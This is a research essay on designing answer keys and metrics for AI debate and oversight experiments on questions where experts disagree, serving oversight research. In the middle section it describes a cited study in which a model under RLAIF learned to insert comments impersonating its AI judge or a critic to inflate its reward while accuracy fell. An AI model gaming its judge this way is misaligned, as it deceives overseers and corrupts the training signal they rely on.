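Questions that divide experts can also make a real difference in skill look smaller. When asked whether an X-ray shows a medical device such as a tube, the three radiologists averaged 98% on images where the panel was unanimous, and GPT-5.1 scored 72%. On images that split the panel, the radiologists averaged 67% and GPT-5.1 scored 60%, so the gap shrank from 26 points to 7.

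Elangovan and colleagues argue that soft labels don't escape this problem. Their derivation assumes a majority label, so it doesn't prove the point, but the Brier score, where lower is better, partly supports it. If 60% of experts say yes, a judge who reports 60% has an expected score of 0.24, and a judge who knows nothing and reports 50% scores 0.25. An expert who must answer yes or no, and says yes 60% of the time, averages 0.48, much worse than the ignorant judge. A soft key can still expose a judge who claims 95% certainty, who would score 0.36, so it detects overconfidence better than it detects knowledge.

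They propose reporting results separately for each level of agreement and relying more on questions where experts agree. That is sensible for ranking diagnostic systems, but in an oversight test it would shift weight back to settled questions.

A small, divided panel may reveal little, as *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) shows. Dolphin and Knowles used 78 cases with three dermatologists each. They held out one dermatologist at a time, combined the other two's diagnoses with the same weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, and scored both the held-out dermatologist and three AI models against the result. This gave 234 comparisons.

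| Measure | Held-out dermatologist | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice matches the other two's top diagnosis | 28.6% | 29.1% | 21.8% | 17.1% |
| Any choice matches any of theirs | 74.4% | 68.4% | 56.8% | 55.1% |

On the strict measure, the best model matched the dermatologist, since its half-point lead came from one comparison out of 234. On the loose measure, it trailed by six points. Dolphin and Knowles describe these scores as agreement with peers, so a score of 29% doesn't mean that the model or the dermatologist was wrong 71% of the time. The sample was also unusually hard. The public data combined the three dermatologists' diagnoses in one list, and the researchers could separate them in only 78 of 318 usable cases. Those 78 tended to be cases where the panel was less decisive.

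None of these medical studies included a debate, and their keys record doctors' opinions of images. The studies therefore show how a soft key works, but not whether debate brings judges' answers closer to one.

### Weighting experts by estimated reliability

An experimenter who wants the third kind of number, the chance that an answer is true, needs to give more accurate experts more weight. Suppose one expert is right 90% of the time and says no, while two others are each right 60% of the time and say yes. If their mistakes are independent and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds for "yes" are (0.6/0.4)² to 0.9/0.1, or 2.25 to 9. "Yes" therefore has a 20% chance of being true, even though two thirds of the experts chose it.

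The difficulty is knowing who is right 90% of the time when there is no answer key. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a solution for patient records, where several clinicians might record the same fact differently. Starting from a rough guess at the answers, such as the majority vote, the method repeats two steps, which Toloka's *DawidSkene* documentation sets out for a modern software version:

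1. use the experts' current error rates to estimate the probability of each answer to each question;
2. use those probabilities to estimate each expert's error rates again.

The method gives less weight to an expert who often disagrees with the current estimated answers, then updates those answers. It repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing. It estimates each expert's error rates separately for each answer, so it can show that one radiologist rarely misses a fracture but often reports one that isn't there.

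The basic method assumes that every question has one true answer, that each expert's error rates are the same on every question, and that, given the true answer, the experts make their mistakes independently. It also requires the same experts to answer many questions and to be right more often than not. If most are systematically wrong, the method can infer the opposite of the true answers.

The assumption that experts vote independently is weakest on contested questions. Suppose the seven experts who trust the larger tutoring study trained in the same tradition and usually vote together. Because they agree so often, the method may rate each of them as 80% reliable and the three dissenters as 60%. Treating the votes as independent, it then gives "yes" a probability of 99.98%. If the seven votes are really one shared opinion that is 80% reliable, the probability is about 54%. A plain vote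 count would have put 70% in the key, so the statistical correction can turn a known disagreement into false near-certainty.

### Comparing the vote with the predicted vote

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) presents a method that is meant to find the correct answer when only a minority knows it. Respondents answer the question and predict how others will answer. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than predicted.

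Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect to be outnumbered. The average prediction for the "yes" vote is therefore very high. The actual "yes" vote is lower than predicted, so "no" wins.

To explain why this should work, Prelec and colleagues imagine two possible worlds. In the world where Philadelphia isn't the capital, 60% of people would say yes, and in the world where it is, 90% would. People know both percentages but not which world they are in, so they predict a yes vote somewhere between 60% and 90%. The actual yes vote is 60%, below the predictions, which shows that Philadelphia isn't the capital.

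They also prove that votes and confidence alone can't do this, even when respondents are perfectly rational. In both of their model questions, two thirds of people vote yes with 67% confidence and one third vote no with 83% confidence, but the correct answers are opposite because respondents started with different background evidence. Working out the averages from their model gives the following.

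| | Philadelphia | Columbia, South Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting "yes, it's the capital" | 67% | 67% |
| Average probability given to "yes" | 50% | 50% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

A soft key built from shares would give both questions 67%, and one built from average confidence would give both 50%, because the questions differ only in the predictions.

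On 490 real questions, the method made 21% fewer errors than majority vote. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where most predictions were close to an even split and left little room for surprise. In one study, dermatologists classified 80 skin lesions as benign or malignant, and in another, art professionals estimated the prices of artworks. For a $100,000 artwork, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly saying it was worth more than $30,000, but the majority was right only 10% of the time, because everyone voted knowing that expensive works are rare. The method called a work expensive if only about 25% of the professionals voted that way.

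All 490 questions had answers that someone could look up or verify. Prelec and colleagues suggest using the method for legal and historical disputes too, since it works on one question at a time and doesn't require a record of past answers. That is a prediction from the theory, which assumes that each answer gets more votes when it is true than when it is false, that respondents have a fair idea of how the vote would split in each case, that they report honestly, and that there are many of them. *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) states that the guarantee holds as the number of respondents grows without limit.

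A panel of ten is too small for this method to be reliable. If the ten tutoring experts predict on average that 83% will say yes, and only 70% do, the method selects "no". But the 13-point gap is smaller than the standard error for ten experts.

Experts may also know too much about one another. If they have read each other's papers, they can predict the vote almost exactly, whichever answer is true, so neither answer will get many more votes than predicted. Or they may underestimate how many colleagues distrust every study without random assignment. "No" would then be surprisingly popular because experts misjudged their colleagues, even if those who chose it had no special knowledge. Prelec and colleagues add that on controversial topics, a respondent could help a favoured answer win by deliberately predicting too few votes for it, and they propose a scoring rule that rewards honesty.

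Even when the conditions hold, the method selects the best answer given the available evidence, which may be misleading. Its basic output is also a single answer, so an experimenter who adopts it is again using a hard key.

### What happens to a judge who is right against the majority

Suppose an answer is true but only 30% of experts accept it. A debate convinces one judge, who gives the answer a 90% probability. Another judge ignores the debate and reports the experts' 30%.

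| Report for the true answer | Score against the soft key | Score against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | (0.9 − 0.3)² + 0.21 = 0.57 | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0 + 0.21 = 0.21 | (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 |

The soft key reverses the order, so an experimenter who used it would record that debate had harmed the first judge, even though debate had worked as its designers hoped.

A defender of soft keys can reply that minorities are usually wrong. Suppose answers with 30% support turn out to be true 30% of the time. A judge who gave all of them 90% would then average 0.57 against the truth as well, and one who gave them 30% would average 0.21. On these assumptions, the soft key scores both judges fairly and rightly penalises a judge who backs every minority view.

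The reply fails for a judge who can tell which minority views are true. If this judge gives 90% to the 30% of these answers that are true and 10% to the rest, the judge scores 0.01 every time against the truth. Against the soft key, the judge's average is 0.3 × 0.57 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.35, which is worse than the 0.21 for copying the experts. Even when the shares are perfectly calibrated, the soft key penalises a judge for knowing more than the experts' vote reveals. A test that gives the best score for reporting the experts' current opinion can't show whether an oversight method improves on that opinion.

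The damage would be greater if a developer trained models on such scores. A judge could get the best available score by estimating the experts' vote and ignoring the arguments, and debaters would learn to argue about what most experts believe.

Replacing the share of experts with a better estimate of the truth reduces the problem. An experimenter could collect old disputes that later evidence has settled, count how often the majority was right when experts split seven to three, and use that frequency in the key. If the majority was right 80% of the time, the entry for the tutoring question would be 0.8. But every question with the same split gets the same entry, so scoring against the key still can't show that a judge has found out which of these majorities were wrong. Weighting experts or comparing votes with predictions could give such questions different entries, but only where the assumptions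 of those methods hold.

### Questions that a share of opinion does answer

The objection doesn't apply if the question is itself about opinion. "What share of education researchers would say, after reading these studies, that the programme raised scores?" has a true answer, which a large enough random sample of researchers would reveal. A judge who reports 90% when the share is 30% has made a mistake, even if the programme did raise scores. A school board that wants to know how divided the field is needs this answer. An experimenter can also use the question to test whether two confident debaters leave a judge with a false impression of what researchers believe.

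Some questions also have a frequency as their answer. If 70% of tutored pupils improved, the right key for the chance that a randomly chosen tutored pupil improved is 0.7, and experts don't need to vote on it.

Other questions fall between fact and opinion. Prelec and colleagues suggest rewording a forecast about global temperature to ask whether a particular rise is more likely than not "given current evidence". A judge can answer that question well and still be wrong about the temperature. The share of experts who give each answer is a more natural standard for this question than for the forecast itself, but even if seven out of ten experts agree, they may have misread the evidence.

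The experimenter can also ask what share of the panel would spend the money on tutoring rather than music lessons. If 70% would, a judge who answers 70% is right about what the panel prefers, but the school district does not have to agree with those preferences.

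## How can one experiment combine these keys, and what can each measure?

An experimenter doesn't have to use one kind of key for the whole testbed. The tutoring question could sit beside a QuALITY question with a hard key and a forecast that resolves next year. But a Brier score against the share of experts and a Brier score against a later event measure different things, so the experimenter first has to decide what the experiment should find out. There are at least four candidates:

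- judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right;
- calibration, or how closely stated probabilities match how often the answers prove right;
- the agent score difference, the extra reward for arguing the true answer;
- reward reliability, or how well verdicts keep matching the correct answers while a model trains to win them.

A protocol can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, debate made judges more accurate, but they were still overconfident, especially when they reported confidence above 80%.

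### When accurate verdicts make a poor reward

Most debate experiments never train a model on the verdicts. Kenton and colleagues (2024) kept the models fixed and used judges' accuracy as a stand-in for how useful the verdicts would be in training. Accuracy can be a poor stand-in because training strengthens whatever the judge rewards, including its mistakes.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. RLAIF is RLHF with an AI model in place of the human raters. Here, a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to monitor training.

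Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the solutions' accuracy peaked and then fell. The model had learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. In the debate version, the same model also wrote short critiques and earned a reward for each vote against the solution. With the critiques, the verdicts matched the correct answers for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers.

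The result depended on a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critic won almost every time by writing at length.

An experimenter without the correct answers would have seen only the rising reward. A testbed of only contested questions therefore can't reveal this failure.

Two judges with the same accuracy can differ in how useful their verdicts are for training, because the type of mistake also matters. In the three pairings where debate helped in Elasky and colleagues' May 2026 experiment, it reduced the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, but the rate at which they rejected correct ones stayed roughly the same. Elasky and colleagues argue that approving a wrong solution does more harm, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

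### How much does arguing for the truth pay?

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong way to compare protocols. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which a model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. In their trials, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the correct answer to more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems. The judge would therefore be more than 90% accurate without supervising anything, and would believe a deceptive model just as readily.

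They propose the agent score difference instead, which takes two runs of the same protocol. In one run the model argues for the true answer, and the judge gives that answer a probability *t*. In the other it argues for the false answer, and the judge gives the false answer a probability *f*. The difference is log *t* − log *f*, which is about 0.29 if the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6. For the judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero.

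Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a version based on Brier scores in their experiment, because logarithms can become infinite. It simplifies to 2(*t* − *f*), which is twice the gap between the two probabilities. The gap is 1 if the judge always believes the truth and never believes a falsehood.

The study used 100 school mathematics problems, each with a plausible wrong answer written by a model. GPT-4o-mini was the judge. Three stronger models argued, two of them both with and without a calculator.

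| Protocol | Agent score difference | Half of it (*t* − *f*) |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37–1.42 | 0.68–0.71 |
| Judge answers alone | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| Judge reads one argument for one side | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28–0.37 | 0.14–0.18 |

Debate beat consultancy by much more than it beat a judge answering alone. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that consultancy did so badly because questioning the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. But the consultants also had a different prompt, which told them it didn't matter whether their answer or arguments were correct, so the experiment can't separate the two causes. Sudhir and colleagues call the experiment small and demonstrative, and all the models it used are now old.

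Their case against accuracy is strongest when the model chooses its own side, as in OpenTrust. If the experimenter assigns the true and the false answer equally often, the judge's average probability on the truth is

½*t* + ½(1 − *f*) = ½ + ½(*t* − *f*).

This average ranks protocols in the same order as the Brier-based agent score difference, so random assignment removes much of the conflict between the two measures.

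The agent score difference has its own weaknesses. Experimenters measure it by telling a model to argue for a falsehood, and a model that was deceptive without instructions might argue differently. An average can also hide dangerous cases. If the difference is 1 on nine questions and −1 on a tenth, the average is 0.8, even though the protocol fully rewards the false answer on the tenth. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases as well.

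### What a soft key leaves of the difference

A soft key doesn't say which answer is true, so the experimenter has to average the agent score difference over both possibilities. Suppose answer A is right with probability *q*, and let *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub> be the scores for arguing A and B. Arguing for the truth gains *s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub> if A is right and *s*<sub>B</sub> − *s*<sub>A</sub> if B is right. The expected difference is

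*q*(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>) + (1 − *q*)(*s*<sub>B</sub> − *s*<sub>A</sub>) = (2*q* − 1)(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>).

Suppose a debater's score is the judge's final probability for its answer, and the judge gives A 80% and B 20%. If A is certainly right, the debater defending the right answer scores 0.6 more than its opponent. If A has a 70% chance of being right, that difference averages (0.7 − 0.3) × 0.6 = 0.24. If the chance is 50%, it averages zero whatever probabilities the judge reports.

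An item on which experts split seven to three therefore keeps 40% of the signal, provided that the majority is right on 70% of such items. An evenly split item keeps none. The gap between protocols shrinks by the same factor. If *s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub> is 0.6 under debate and 0.4 under consultancy, debate's lead on the seven-to-three items falls from 0.20 to 0.08.

A larger difference on these items is not always better either. The table below gives both measures for a debate in which A has a 70% chance of being right.

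| Judge's probability for A | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected agent score difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

A judge gets the best Brier score by reporting 70%, but the agent score difference is largest when the judge is certain of A. Choosing protocols by that difference alone would therefore favour those that make judges overconfident in the likelier answer.

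### What a wrong hard key does

The experimenter could avoid the shrinkage by using the majority's answer as a hard key, but that key would be wrong on some items. As in ordinary tests, a key with an error rate *e* that is independent of the judges' mistakes shrinks the gap between protocols by the factor 1 − 2*e*. If the key is wrong on 20% of two-choice questions, true accuracies of 80% under debate and 70% under consultancy become measured accuracies of 68% and 62%.

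The gap is now six points instead of ten. The number of questions needed varies with the inverse square of the gap, so it grows by a factor of about 1/0.6², or 2.8. If both protocols use the same questions and their judges' mistakes are unrelated, detecting the gap with 80% probability at the 5% significance level takes about 290 questions with a perfect key and 820 with the faulty one. If each protocol has its own set of questions, the factor is about 3.4, because accuracies closer to 50% also vary more from sample to sample.

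An experimenter who knows the key's error rate can recover the 80% and 70% by subtracting 0.2 from each recorded accuracy and dividing by 0.6. The division also enlarges the random error, so the correction doesn't reduce the number of questions needed. The correction fails if the key's mistakes overlap more with one protocol's mistakes than with the other's.

### Mistakes that the panel and the judge share

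Suppose the panel that set the key got 20 of 100 questions wrong because of a common misconception. The judge in consultancy still holds that misconception at the end, while the judge in debate is usually persuaded to drop it.

| Protocol | Judge really right | Judge right, key wrong | Both wrong | Matches the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 80 | 15 | 5 | 80 − 15 + 5 = 70 |
| Consultancy | 70 | 0 | 20 | 70 − 0 + 20 = 90 |

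Debate is really ten points better, but the experimenter records it as 20 points worse. Each extra mistake that the consultancy judge shares with the panel moves the recorded gap by two points, so more than five per 100 questions would be enough to make consultancy look better. The judge and panel could share mistakes because they had similar training, or because the panel read the AI system's arguments before deciding.

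Some evidence comes from ordinary tests of AI models. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets. Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models, but larger image-recognition models reproduced systematic labelling mistakes more often than smaller ones did. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, a smaller model would have overtaken a larger one on the corrected labels if mislabelled examples had increased by 6%.

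Using an AI model's answers as the key creates a similar problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Using one model's answers as the key made weaker models look more accurate than they were and stronger models less accurate. If a panel of AI models supplies the key, a protocol could therefore score lower because it made judges more accurate than the panel.

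*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on a set of biology questions, but two other language models judging the answers put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Both judges were worse at recognising Gemma's correct and incorrect answers than Qwen's. Correcting the results with one set of error rates for both models widened the false gap to 33 and 22 points. A different method, which used separate human-labelled examples for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but overstated its lead at about 14 or 15 points.

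The same thing happens in the invented example, where the key marks 15 of the debate judge's 20 mistakes as wrong, but only 10 of the consultancy judge's 30. To correct for a faulty key, an experimenter has to estimate its error rates separately for debate and consultancy, using questions whose answers are known.

### The tutoring question under all four designs

The factual part of the tutoring question is whether the lottery winners will average at least three points more than the losers in May 2028. The value part is whether such a gain is worth the money.

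Experts could disagree about the factual part after reading the same research. Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024), in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, combined the results of many randomised trials. In the studies most relevant to large American programmes, the average effect was a third to a half as large as in the full set. Education Week (2025) reports that schools often struggle to reproduce the conditions that research supports, such as individual or very small-group tutoring at least three times a week, for about 50 hours over a semester. An expert who expects the district to meet these conditions will predict a larger gain than one who expects it to run a typical large programme.

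Suppose a judge gives "yes" a 50% chance before a debate and 80% after it, and the ten experts again split seven to three. The four designs handle the factual part as follows.

| Design | What the experimenter records | When scoring happens | Result for the judge at 80% | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed resolution | The test result | After May 2028 | Brier score of 0.04 if yes, 0.64 if no | How close the judge came to what happened, on one question |
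| Hidden information | The planted answer in a case file about an invented district, here "no" | The same day | 0.64 | Whether the debate led the judge to the planted answer |
| Adjudication panel | A lasting split, with each side's reasons | When the panel finishes | No score for the answer | Whether the judge's reasons identify what divides the panel |
| Soft key | 70% for "yes" | When the experts have voted | 0.22, compared with 0.25 before the debate | How close the judge came to expert opinion |

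The hidden-information design needs a substitute question because nobody yet knows the May 2028 result. The judge in that row reads a different debate, about the invented district, and the 80% is the judge's answer to the substitute question. A bad score shows that the judge was wrong about the case file, but it isn't evidence about the real programme.

The experimenter can leave the panel's item open and still use it, either by checking whether the judge names the disagreement over which study to trust or by having the judge rate objections that the experts have already rated.

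The soft key gives the judge a slightly better score after the debate, although it would penalise a judge who rightly sided with the three dissenters. Since the experts and the judge answered the same question about May 2028, the experimenter can compare both answers with the result once it is known. A comparison on one item would show little, but comparisons on many items could show whether debate helps judges do better than the experts' vote.

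The value question needs different treatment, because later events can't settle it. Suppose tutoring costs $500 per pupil.

In a case file, the experimenter can state the values as well as the facts. The file might specify that the invented district will pay up to $400 per pupil for a three-point gain. If tutoring costs more than that, the answer is "no" even if it produces exactly that gain, and the experimenter can score the judge immediately. This tests whether the judge applies the district's stated priorities when a debater argues persuasively against them, but not whether $400 is the right limit.

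A panel could record that tutoring is worth buying only if a district is willing to pay at least $500 for such a gain. The experimenter would check whether the judge gives the same conditional answer. A soft key could record only the split in the panel's preferences.

### A proposed plan for a mixed test

None of the debate experiments described so far combined all these keys. The following plan is a proposal, not an established method.

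1. Split questions that mix facts and values, and assign each part its type of key before any debate takes place. Write down what will happen if the key fails, for example if the district cancels the test.
2. Add settled questions in the same style, so that judges can't tell which ones they are.
3. Give the panel some of the settled questions without their answers, to estimate how often it is wrong.
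4. Assign judges at random to debate or consultancy. Record each judge's probability and reasons before and after the AI systems' arguments.
5. Report results separately for each type of key, with confidence intervals, and name the main comparison in advance.
6. If a model will train on the verdicts, keep checking them against settled questions during training.

Choosing the key before seeing the results prevents the experimenter from picking whichever one makes debate look better. Suppose debate moves judges closer to the experts' vote but further from later outcomes. An experimenter who had not yet chosen a key could report the first result and play down the second.

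Recording the judge's initial view lets researchers separate what the judge already believed from what changed during the session. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, judges with mainstream views went from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies, which the final answers alone could not have shown. Carro and colleagues did not tell the debaters what the judges initially believed, as the debaters might otherwise have tailored their arguments.

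However, stating a view first may make a judge reluctant to abandon it. To check for this, the experimenter could ask a small, randomly chosen group of judges for only a final answer and compare them with the other judges.

A follow-up question can test whether the judge learned more than which side to pick. In a separate experiment, Carro and colleagues had judges read a debate about one statement, then asked them about a related statement on the same topic. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as evidence that the benefit carries over, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 1.0).

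Pooling the results would hide differences between the keys. Suppose debate improves the Brier score by 0.05 on 100 settled items and by 0.01 on 40 forecasts, but worsens it by 0.02 on 60 items with soft keys. The pooled average, an improvement of about 0.02, would not show that debate had moved judges away from expert opinion on the contested items. Forty forecasts are also far too few to detect a difference of 0.01, which would take about 784.

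Settled questions help the experimenter interpret a disappointing result. If debate fails to beat consultancy even on these, the debaters may be too weak or the judges inattentive, so a failure on contested questions is weak evidence about the effect of expert disagreement. If debate beats consultancy on settled questions but shows no benefit on items with soft keys, the experimenter should first check whether the sample was large enough, because a divided vote removes much of the signal.

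The panel's estimated error rate will be rough. If the panel gets 10 of 50 settled questions wrong, its true error rate could plausibly be from 11% to 33%. A recorded gap of six points between protocols would then mean a true gap of about 8 to 18 points, before allowing for chance in the six points. This calculation also assumes that the mistakes are independent, and the panel is probably wrong more often on contested questions than on settled ones. Fiedler recommends publishing such error rates with their uncertainty, and making weaker claims when the rates are high or differ between the systems being compared.

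### The designs compared

| Design | What it measures | Delay | Cost | Main bias | Fit to value-laden questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed resolution | Accuracy and calibration over many questions; an agent score difference limited by the uncertainty of the outcomes | Months or years for new events; none for old disputes | Low per question, but the test may need hundreds or thousands | Disputes that resolve are unrepresentative, and old ones risk temporal leakage | Poor: later events settle only factual parts |
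| Hidden information | Accuracy, calibration and the full agent score difference; reward reliability if a model trains on the verdicts | None once the material is ready | Low with existing texts, high for new case files that experts must screen | The judge may lack facts, whereas experts often weigh the same facts differently | Limited: the file has to state which values to apply |
| Adjudication panel | Agreement with the experts' verdict, and whether the judge identifies their reasons | Usually days or weeks | High: several experts must read, discuss and write | The panel and the judge may share mistakes | Moderate: the panel can record which values lead to which answer |
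| Soft key | Closeness to expert opinion, or to an estimated chance of being right; a reduced agent score difference | Usually days or weeks | Moderate to high: ten or more experts per question | A judge who is right against the majority scores badly | Moderate: the key can record how preferences divide, but not which are right |
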